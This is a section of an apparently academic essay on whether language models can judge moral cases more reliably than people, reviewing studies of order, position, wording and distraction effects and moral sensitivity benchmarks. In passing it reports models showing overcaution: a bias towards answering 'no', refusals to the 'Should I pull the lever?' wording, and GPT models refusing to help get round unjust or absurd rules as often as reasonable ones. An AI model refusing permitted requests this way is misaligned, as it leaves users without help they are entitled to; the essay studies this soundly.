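The best-known evidence that tired people judge worse is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges ruled for the prisoner in about 65% of cases at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that a run of decisions wears judges down until they take the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

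However, the cases were not heard in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each prison's group. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

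Andreas Glöckner then showed by simulation in 2016 that some of the decline could arise without tiredness. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore end the session mostly with cases that are decided unfavourably. Other critics found the size of the effect hard to believe, since hunger that powerful would seriously disrupt most workplaces by noon.

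The explanation rests on the theory that acts of self-control draw on a limited mental resource, which has also lost support. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment testing the theory, with over 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. Claims that people's surroundings alter their moral judgments without their noticing have also weakened. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, later research has shown that, for example, sitting at a dirty desk doesn't produce deeply different moral judgments.

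People's attention does flag in long, monotonous tasks. In experiments in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump, and they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Judging moral problems all afternoon probably has a similar effect. But people can stop for the day when they tire, and the parole study gives no trustworthy estimate of how much worse their judgments would be if they continued.

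### The cases that come to mind

Most people who test a principle use the cases they happen to think of, which are not a fair sample. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Most of their participants thought that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. In fact, K is more often the third. Similarly, a philosopher looking for cases of harming one person to save several will think of trolleys before vaccination policy.

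A principle people already have in mind also influences which cases they look for. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many students guessed a narrower rule, such as "go up by two", proposed triples like 8, 10, 12 that fitted the guess, and took each success as confirmation. Only six announced the right rule without first announcing a wrong one. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have refuted "go up by two", but students had little reason to think of it while they were trying examples that fitted.

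In 2003, Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich found a bias closer to the moral case when they asked 112 university students for arguments for and against their own positions on three public issues. The students produced more arguments for their own side on every issue, and those with higher cognitive ability did no better. Applying these findings to moral philosophy takes some inference, since this study tested arguments rather than cases and the tasks with letters and number rules are even less similar, but the inference seems safe.

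The trolley literature may contain an example of an order effect. Thomson used the loop case as a counterexample to the principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means, and she and most of her readers met it as a variation on Switch. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka recalls giving students a looping case after one like Footbridge. Most of those who gave an opinion said that turning the trolley would be wrong. In an online survey, people who saw a looping case first were evenly split. If philosophers had first considered the loop after a case like Footbridge, they might have kept the principle.

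### Learning or distortion

All this counts against human judges only if order effects are mistakes, and some may come from reasoning, since an earlier case can reveal a consideration that bears on a later one. Thomson changed her mind about Switch after thinking about a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself. Ezio Di Nucci, also commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, reports that when survey participants see the self-sacrifice case first, the usual approval of Switch disappears. Thomson published her reasons, but that alone doesn't justify calling her thoughtful and the participants biased.

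In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe consistency reasoning, in which someone notices that they have judged two cases differently although the cases seem alike in every way that matters, and revises one of the judgments. Peter Singer relies on it when he compares ignoring distant poverty with ignoring a child drowning in front of you. On this view, a person who condemns pushing someone in front of a trolley, and then judges switching the trolley to another track more harshly than they otherwise would, may be reasoning well even without stating a principle.

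Consistency alone does not settle which verdict should change. People who see Switch first could equally well become more tolerant of the push in Footbridge, and they hardly do. A defender can answer that the verdict on Footbridge is firmer, like one of Rawls's fixed points, so the verdict on Switch should change. But then people who see Switch first should also lower their opinion of it once they reach Footbridge. Most of the experiments cannot show whether they would. Wiegmann and colleagues did not let participants change earlier answers, so anyone who learned something from Footbridge could not go back and apply it to Switch.

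Schwitzgebel discusses a related criticism from Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, who reserve the term "genuine ordering effects" for differences measured after participants have seen everything. They also point out that perception shows order effects, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees that the existence of an effect alone proves little, but considers shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points large enough to worry about. He also doubts that experts learn anything from two cases they have known for years. This seems right, and it makes learning a poor explanation of the philosophers' shifting verdicts. It is less persuasive for students who are seeing a trolley problem for the first time.

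The question about double effect met Horne and Livengood's standard because everyone answered it after seeing all the cases. In 2012 the philosophers' answers still depended on the order of the cases. This was the most direct evidence that order has a lasting effect on principles, but the result did not replicate in 2015.

The legal experiments give mixed evidence on whether earlier cases change judgments by revealing new considerations. In the shipwreck study, the captain's case could have shown participants that the sailors could have drawn lots, which makes the secret killing of the apprentice look worse. But if earlier cases work this way, drawing attention to those considerations directly should have the same effect. Troop and Lagnado tried manipulations of this kind and could not reproduce the shift.

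Their test is one way to tell learning from distortion. Another is to check whether the change carries over to new cases that share the relevant feature, but not to cases that only look similar. How long a change lasts is a weaker guide, because mistakes can persist too. Horne, Powell and Hummel found in 2015 that a single dilemma could lower people's confidence in a principle of saving the most lives, and that the change lasted for several hours.

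The most informative test would let people revise their verdicts after seeing every case. Researchers would randomly assign people to two groups and show both groups the same cases in different orders, then invite everyone to change any of their verdicts. If the earlier cases had taught people something, the two groups should reach roughly the same final verdicts, since both would have seen all the cases. If the verdicts still differed, order would have distorted those of at least one group, though researchers could not tell which from the difference alone.

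## Order and wording effects in language models

A language model does not get tired or hungry, so part of premise 2 is true of it. But order and wording can change a model's answers too. An earlier case in the same context may change the verdict on a later one, an order effect that psychologists also find in people. A model choosing between listed options may show a position effect, favouring the option that comes first or the one labelled "B". The answer may also depend on whether the question is if an act is permissible or if it is wrong. A programmer can prevent order effects by starting a new conversation for every case, but wording and position can still affect the answer, because each question must be worded in some way and its options listed in some order.

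### Earlier cases in the same context

The most direct test would ask a model about Switch and then Footbridge in one conversation, ask in the reverse order in another, and compare the verdicts. This test would be easy to run, but few researchers, if any, seem to have published one, and there seem to be no results for the leading models of late 2026. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave four OpenAI models both dilemmas, but separately. The evidence on order therefore comes mostly from other kinds of question.

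In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 models on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing. One pair asks whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "yes" and once as "no", and measured how much this changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question. The average change was 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models and 71 points in one of the smallest.

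Some of this influence is reasonable, since anyone who has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in one model the influence also depended on the instructions, which don't affect how two questions about chess are logically related. An earlier "yes" made a later "yes" more likely for 12% of the pairs when the model was told to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81% when it was described as a helpful assistant. Few of the questions were moral ones, and Armstrong chose the first answers instead of letting the models give them, so these figures are a poor guide to how far Footbridge would change a verdict on Switch. They do show that an earlier answer can influence a model's next one when nobody has asked it to be consistent.

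Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a protocol that would suit the trolley cases. The tester asks two questions in both orders, keeps the first answer in the conversation, and repeats everything with the answer labels swapped. In a pilot, one small model put almost all its probability on a single answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. When answers are this one-sided, an order effect will usually either reverse the answer or not appear at all, and asking the same question a hundred times reveals little more than asking it once.

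Question order affects some models more than others. In the personality questionnaires of *CAPE* (2025), changing the order of the questions made little difference to the results of two GPT models but shifted those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B.

In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) asked 11 models how much money they would give up to spare another person electric shocks, either in a single decision or trial by trial. The models kept an average of 36 pence in the single decision and £7.28 when deciding trial by trial. GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to keeping £8.14, while two of the Qwen models kept nothing in either format. When the text also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock, the average fell to £4.86. The people in the original experiment also kept more in a sequence than in a single decision, but unlike the models' average, the amount they kept rose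 further as the consequences became more concrete.

The effect is large, but earlier choices may not be the cause. The single-decision version asked "What would you choose to do?", while the sequential version asked how much the model would spend on this trial. A question about spending may invite a compromise that the open question does not. The task also repeats one dilemma, so it cannot show how judging a different case first would affect a verdict.

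### The position and labels of the options

Position effects can look like moral preferences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The models chose between two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and Takemoto inferred moral preferences from their choices, such as a preference for saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg found that the program that wrote the scenarios had distributed their features unevenly. When the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, one label always went with the passengers and the other with the pedestrians. A model that always picked the same label would therefore seem to consistently favour one group over the other.

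Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and gave 50,000 of them to four models in 16 formats, which differed in the order of the outcomes, the labels, the punctuation and minor wording. The table shows how often a model's answer differed from the one it gave in the original format, excluding replies that did not pick an outcome.

| Model | Changed when the outcomes swapped places | Changed when letters replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Same answer in all 16 formats |
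|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 20% | 12.6% |

When the outcomes swapped places, Mistral changed its answer more than half the time, which is more often than a model guessing at random would. This happened because it tended to choose the same label whatever the label described. The largest model was much more consistent, but it gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only about one scenario in eight.

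The researchers then picked out pairs of outcomes that differed in a single respect. For the largest model, they compared the original prompt with two that swapped the outcomes, one using numbered labels and one using letters. The three answers failed to agree in 4% of the pairs that set humans against pets, 16% of those that set more lives against fewer, and 76% of those that set men against women. (Three coin tosses fail to agree 75% of the time.)

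Oh and Demberg take their results to suggest that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. That conclusion seems too strong for the largest model. Someone who thinks sex makes no difference to whose life to save, but has to pick one person, must choose on some irrelevant basis. Anyone testing principles this way should let the model answer that neither option is better. Otherwise, a forced choice between equally good options will look like a judgment that one is better.

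Between January and April 2026, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers asked each model which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated a different one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. They wrote a question for each of the 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity, 126 in all, and asked each question with the wrongs in both orders. They wanted to know whether a model's choices fit any ranking of the principles. No ranking fits if, for example, the model judges violating principle A worse than violating B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

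Each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, one for each combination of severity level and order. Of the 60 sets, 36 fit a ranking. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or changed where the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok's choices put physical harm at the top of the list in one order and second from the bottom in the other. GPT-5.2 did best, with three of its six comparisons unaffected. One reversed choice among 21 can be enough to alter a ranking, so the figure of 26 out of 30 makes the effect look larger than it is. Wasson and colleagues also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, which might have made the choices less steady.

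Training can reduce position effects. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. Reversing the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced the changes further, to 2.1%. As with EthicsSuite, a stable verdict can still be wrong, and the trained model was slightly worse at picking the right moral for a fable, with 53.4% correct compared with 56.5% before training.

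### The form of the question

An example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* distinguishes omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, from a bias towards the word "no". Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Or, worded the other way, do you stay on the call rather than help? A judge with an omission bias says "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, while a judge with a bias towards the word "no" says it both times and so contradicts himself.

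*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports two biases in language models. The first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. This study used 13 moral dilemmas, about topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded.

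The third study found that these biases also appear in everyday dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues adapted posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, for instance by putting a partner before friends. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two forms of question, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. On questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant doing something new, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

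The fourth study traced the biases to the further training, or fine-tuning, that turns a program for continuing text into a chatbot. It compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. This evidence comes from a single family of models, but it suggests that the biases did not simply come from human writing and that developers might be able to train them away.

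Correcting a model's biases first requires deciding which ones to remove. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that this requires a choice of values. Their example is a self-driving car that can swerve and hit one pedestrian instead of three, where neither swerving nor staying on course is neutral. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so what Cheung and colleagues measure as omission bias may partly be a defensible moral view. The bias towards answering "no" has no such defence, because nobody can coherently refuse both to leave a call and to stay on it.

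Himmelreich found that the form of the question also matters in the trolley cases. When the prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said "yes" in 14% of 100 attempts, compared with 99% when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from refusals and evasive replies to the first wording. On Footbridge, GPT-4o almost always rejected the push, whatever the wording. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, said "yes" to pushing in at most 7% of attempts under each of three wordings that asked "Should I?", but called the push permissible in 92%. The 92% may not reflect its verdict on Footbridge, since on Switch it kept answering "yes" after Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

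Asking a model "Should I?" is different from asking whether an act is permissible, because someone can think an act permissible and still advise against it. Thomson's principles concern what the bystander may do, so if a programmer tests them by asking "Should I?", some of the counterexamples will come from the difference between advice and permission.

### Removing the effects

Premise 2 is therefore false of the models in these studies. But a programmer can take precautions with a model that would be impossible with a person. For each case, the procedure would be:

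1. Start a fresh context, with no earlier cases or answers in it.
2. Ask for a verdict with the options in both orders, and with more than one set of labels.
3. Repeat this in several wordings, including some in which "yes" means that the act is permissible and some in which "yes" means that it is wrong.
4. Convert the answers into verdicts, average them, and record how much they disagree.

Testing each case with two orders, two sets of labels and four wordings takes 16 questions, so 100,000 cases take 1.6 million. A person who judged Footbridge 16 times would remember the earlier answers, so psychologists would need new participants for every case to make it the first one each person judges. A model can judge every case in a fresh context, without access to its earlier answers. This gives models an advantage over human participants, but the advantage comes from the procedure, not from any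 steadiness in the models' judgment.

Conditions can still differ between fresh contexts. Himmelreich gave the same version of GPT-4o the same Switch prompt on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. He suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model. A programmer could guard against this by repeating the test on different days or by running a downloaded model that nobody else can alter.

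Averaging a model's answers across versions of a question removes a bias that helps an option in some versions and hurts it in others. Suppose a model chooses "push" 70% of the time when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, and the position effect cancels out if coming first helps an option as much as coming second hurts it. A bias towards "no" cancels in the same way when "no" permits the act in half the questions and forbids it in the other half.

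Now suppose that fine-tuning has also lowered the model's approval of every active intervention by 20 points, whatever the wording. The two figures fall to 50% and 20%, and their average falls to 35%. No one could tell from the answers that the average would otherwise have been 55%. Adding more wordings would not remove the bias, because it affects all of them equally. Omission bias may well work this way, since it favours the same option under every wording.

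Averages can also hide disagreement. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across severities and orders, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking of moral principles. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. It is safer to keep the individual answers and treat a case as undecided when they conflict. In training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues similarly scored a comparison as a tie if reversing the order changed the winner.

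Some verdicts also change less than others when a dilemma is reworded. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a pay rise by crediting a colleague. The models recommended honesty more often if they reasoned before answering. Paraphrasing the dilemma or swapping the options rarely changed an honest recommendation but often changed a deceptive one, so combining answers across many wordings would tend to favour honesty. That is welcome if honesty is right in these dilemmas, but a mistaken verdict could be just as stable.

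### Adjusting the verdicts at a separate stage

Fresh contexts have the same drawback as giving each person a single case, because the model never compares one case with another. *SCBO* (2026) describes a similar loss in a program that predicts people's survey answers. A person's answers to related questions tend to be correlated, but a model that receives each question in a separate prompt cannot use one answer to predict the next. The paper therefore groups related questions in one prompt, which requires choosing an order for them. The loss is greater in ethics, because a model that sees each trolley case in a separate context cannot do what Thomson did when she revised her verdict on Switch in light of another case.

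The comparison therefore has to happen at a separate stage, after the programmer has collected verdicts in fresh contexts. The programmer would then put the principle and the conflicting verdicts into a single context and ask the model which to revise. Take the principle about harming one person to spare several, which the usual verdict on Switch supports and the usual verdict on Footbridge contradicts. The prompt has to list one of the two verdicts first. If the model gives up the principle when Footbridge comes first but gives up the Footbridge verdict when Switch comes first, the order is affecting its answer again. This does more damage than an order effect during collection, which could change the verdict on one case, because changing the principle changes what it implies for every case it covers.

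Armstrong's study offers a partial remedy for people who can edit a model's internal workings. Removing one pattern of activity from each model eliminated at least 83% of the earlier answer's influence, but in two models it also changed the answers to questions asked on their own. Armstrong warns that removing this influence may be undesirable in tasks that require consistency across answers, and revising verdicts in light of one another requires such consistency.

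Two different principles can't be averaged, but the programmer can run the revision many times with the cases in different orders and count how often each principle results. Ten conflicting cases can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the programmer would have to test a sample of the orders. If nearly every run ended with the same principle, order would be a minor worry. If the runs split between two principles, the programmer would need some other reason to choose between them. The same experiment would help separate learning from distortion in people, but a person can't forget the first run before starting the second.

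A formal rule like the one Beisbart, Betz and Brun simulated would avoid the problem, because it weighs all the commitments together instead of reading them in sequence. But the 100,000 described cases would first have to be translated into formal sentences, and at that scale a language model would almost certainly do the translation.

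## Whether language models notice what matters in a case

Judging a case, like translating it into formal sentences, requires deciding which of its facts to keep. Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the facts of a situation that matter morally. According to Premise 1, people's attention lapses, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expected a properly programmed AI never to overlook information. A language model receives every word of its prompt, but it can still reach a verdict without taking account of the one fact that should have decided the case.

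### Tidy and untidy descriptions

Thomson's description of Switch mentions the workmen, the two tracks and the switch, and almost nothing else, so her readers don't have to search for the facts that matter. Suppose instead that a judge has to work from the tram company's 80-page incident file, which covers the weather, the brakes and the staff rota. One line records that somebody was repairing the side track. The judge must notice that line before applying any principle about harming one person to spare several.

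Nearly all tests of models' moral competence use tidy descriptions of cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 of these tests and found only one that gave models a raw stream of information to search. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, argues that whoever condenses a real choice into 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters morally.

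A machine would need little ability to notice what matters if it judged only cases whose relevant facts had already been picked out. But the people who wrote those cases would then have decided in advance which facts could count against a principle. Similarly, MedEthEx's list of duties left out the people whom a tuberculosis patient might infect.

### Six models, non-experts and philosophers

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reports two experiments on whether language models notice what matters in a case. The first used 12 vignettes from published collections. Six models and a group of non-experts listed the morally relevant features of each vignette, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared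 the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a machine, and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from unpublished narratives, because it might have hinted at what mattered. They also added answers from professional moral philosophers. The table uses figures converted from the study's estimates to show how often assessors would prefer each system's list of relevant features to the non-experts' list. A dash means that the difference could easily be due to chance.

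| System | Standard vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | not included | – |

On the standard vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts at any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. All six models still matched the non-experts at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. The philosophers also matched the non-experts at these, and were no better than them at any other task.

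Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overstate models' ability because they present only the relevant facts, and picking those out is the hardest part. That may be right, but burying the relevant facts among irrelevant ones was not the only change between the experiments. The models could have seen the published vignettes in training but not the new ones. The non-experts' answers also differed, and every percentage in the table is relative to them, so better human answers would make all the models look worse. (The researchers used the best human answer to each vignette but the first answer from each model, which favored the humans in both experiments.) A cleaner test would use the same cases with and without the irrelevant facts.

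### The same cases with and without noise

Much of the same team later ran that test on newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. The models then saw each case again with irrelevant details added, or after an unrelated short story or conversation.

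A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ran from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A much smaller model failed the test, with some scores close to those for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect distraction.

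Lazar, who worked on both studies, now calls the earlier set of 12 cases "just too small" and says that moral sensitivity in written vignettes "basically seems solved". He allows that the newer test may be too easy. One reason it might be is that averages can hide the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case, and nine of them reappear in its list for the noisy version with a similarity of 0.86. The tenth disappears, and its nearest match scores 0.60. The average is still 0.83. If the missing feature is that someone is standing on the side track, the model has missed what matters most in the case. The researchers also note that a model would pass if it gave the same generic list for every case.

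### Checking answers against experts' lists

A model can give stable answers and still miss the features that matter in a case. *MoReBench* (2025) tests whether models notice them, using 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Each criterion describes something a response should do or avoid, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another model judges whether the response meets each criterion.

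A response's score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the criteria's total weight that it satisfies. It satisfies a negative criterion by not doing what the criterion describes. Suppose a scenario had just three criteria: the response names the patients affected (+3), considers their privacy (+2) and recommends something illegal (−3). A response that named the patients, did not consider their privacy and recommended nothing illegal would earn three points for the first criterion and three for the last, out of a possible eight, and so score 75%.

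In the main results, the reasoning that 14 models wrote out before answering satisfied, on average, 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about AI chess tutors did not mention that students who relied on them might think less independently and so do worse in tournaments.

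The criteria do not favour either side of a dilemma. When experts wrote good analyses defending opposite choices in 30 of the scenarios, the two sets had nearly the same average score (0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect). This makes *MoReBench* a good test of whether a model notices the considerations, but a high score doesn't show that the model's verdict is right, which premise 5 requires. The scores also show that even good human analyses miss much of what the criteria cover.

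Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underrates models because the experts listed everything a good answer should contain, while the models just answered. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write such lists, the lists covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria by weight, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. They also had models rewrite the 44% of criteria that seemed too specific, which raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

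The first result suggests that, when testing principles, it helps to ask for a list of considerations before asking for a verdict. The second is less impressive because more general criteria are usually easier to meet. After the criteria were rewritten, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89, just below Claude Opus 4.6 at 90. The lists also don't separate strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B's lists covered 86% of the experts' criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though Mistral 7B usually changed its answer when Oh and Demberg swapped the options.

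Across 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts' lists. But nearly half of the models' extra points were general advice about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. The experts were more likely to add a consequence specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career or to an institution. A counterexample often depends on a specific fact of that kind, so the models' longer lists may be less useful than they look.

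### Sensitivity or distraction

A model that notices a fact also has to give it the right weight. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this by varying the details of dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save its hostages. The researchers made up to three changes to each dilemma: they spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family.

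They gave 22 models 302 dilemmas and their variations, each in a separate session, and averaged the results over wordings and the order of the options. The variations made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people also became more willing, by about 8 points when the benefit was explicit, 10 when the suffering was vivid and 12 when family was involved. Making the benefit explicit had the largest effect on most models but the smallest on people.

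Some of this could be good judgment. Many people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, so replacing the hostages with family adds a reason to save them, though a strict utilitarian would disagree. Changing the answer because the benefit is made explicit is harder to defend. The original dilemma already says that killing the leader is the only way to save the hostages, so adding that it would "prevent greater loss of life" mostly repeats this. A model that changes its answer either gave that fact too little weight before or gives it too much once it is repeated. Responding to vivid suffering is somewhere in between, since "terrified screams" may show how bad the situation is or may merely upset the reader.

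The study can't separate these explanations, because every change favoured breaking the rule and there was no comparison with irrelevant additions. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) supply part of that comparison in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They put short stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions, and took care that the stories had no bearing on what to do. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 points less likely to choose the rule-following option, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. GPT-4.1's answers changed much less, and the stories had no significant effect on its judgments of other people's conduct.

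A shift of 10 points after a new detail is therefore weak evidence that a small model understood the detail. It is better evidence in a model unaffected by the foul smell. But the eight models that listed much the same features despite noise had read the same stories, and their test asked only for lists. A model could list the same considerations before and after an unpleasant story and still reach a different verdict.

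The wording of a test case can create a counterexample to a principle. If a model approves of killing a gang leader 45% of the time, and 55% after someone adds a line about lives saved, a principle that forbids the killing fits the majority verdict in the first version and conflicts with it in the second. A programmer could write every case with and without such a line, and also test irrelevant sentences of the same length to measure how much they change the approval rate.

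### Long contexts and fatigue

These tests mostly use short prompts, but a model that compares many cases needs a long one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents at lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model did worse with the longer text, by a median of 10.4 percentage points.

Language models can do worse with long prompts even when they can find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by asking models to recite the passage. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B could repeat 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy at solving them was 24 points lower than with short prompts. On one multiple-choice test, adding 30,000 blank spaces lowered Claude 3.5's score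 by about 68 points and GPT-4o's by only one. These are old models, and the difference between them suggests that one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

Models can also become less accurate as they repeat a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up a number at each turn and add it to a running total. Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier answers, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by earlier errors. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer.

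*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) may be the closest match to judging case after case. A small model, Qwen3 8B, processed 400 records in a row, keeping count, handling each new record and flagging any it had seen before. It never lost count, and its handling of the current record stayed fairly stable. But mistakes about whether it had seen a record before became about six times as frequent after step 200. In particular, it flagged a new record as already seen once in 3,860 chances during the first half and 39 times in 3,740 during the second. If moral cases work the same way, a model late in a long session would still judge the current case reasonably well, but would get worse at connecting it with earlier ones, which it must do to seek reflective equilibrium.

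The drop in a model's performance that can occur during a long session is only partly like human fatigue. A person tires with time and effort and recovers by resting, while a model's performance depends on what is in its context. Pausing doesn't help the model, but a programmer can restore its performance at once by starting a new context. The 100,000th case can therefore get the same attention as the first, which no person could manage. Earlier mistakes also affect a model more like a bad precedent than like tiredness. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, as Sinha and colleagues point out, at least until they tire.

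None of these four studies measured moral verdicts, and the weaker models they tested are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are stronger than most of those models, but their favourable results come from short written cases. Even in such cases, a model may notice what matters without acting on it. Lazar reports that when users asked for help getting round a rule, GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate for unjust or absurd rules as for reasonable ones.

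Starting afresh also removes the earlier cases, so it doesn't help when a model has to compare them. *MoReBench*'s scenarios average 195 words, and about 500 of that length fit into 128,000 tokens. Anyone testing a principle on 100,000 cases would have to select or summarize them before the model could revise it. Reminders can help. When Serval disrupted the count with irrelevant text, there were no errors in 20 runs with a short, exact statement of the current total before each record, compared with errors in 15 runs without it. A programmer could repeat the principle and the most relevant earlier verdicts beside each new case. But a person or model has to decide which verdicts are relevant, and a summary can make a case look easier than it is by omitting a detail, such as the man on the side track in Switch.

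## What a larger number of cases can show

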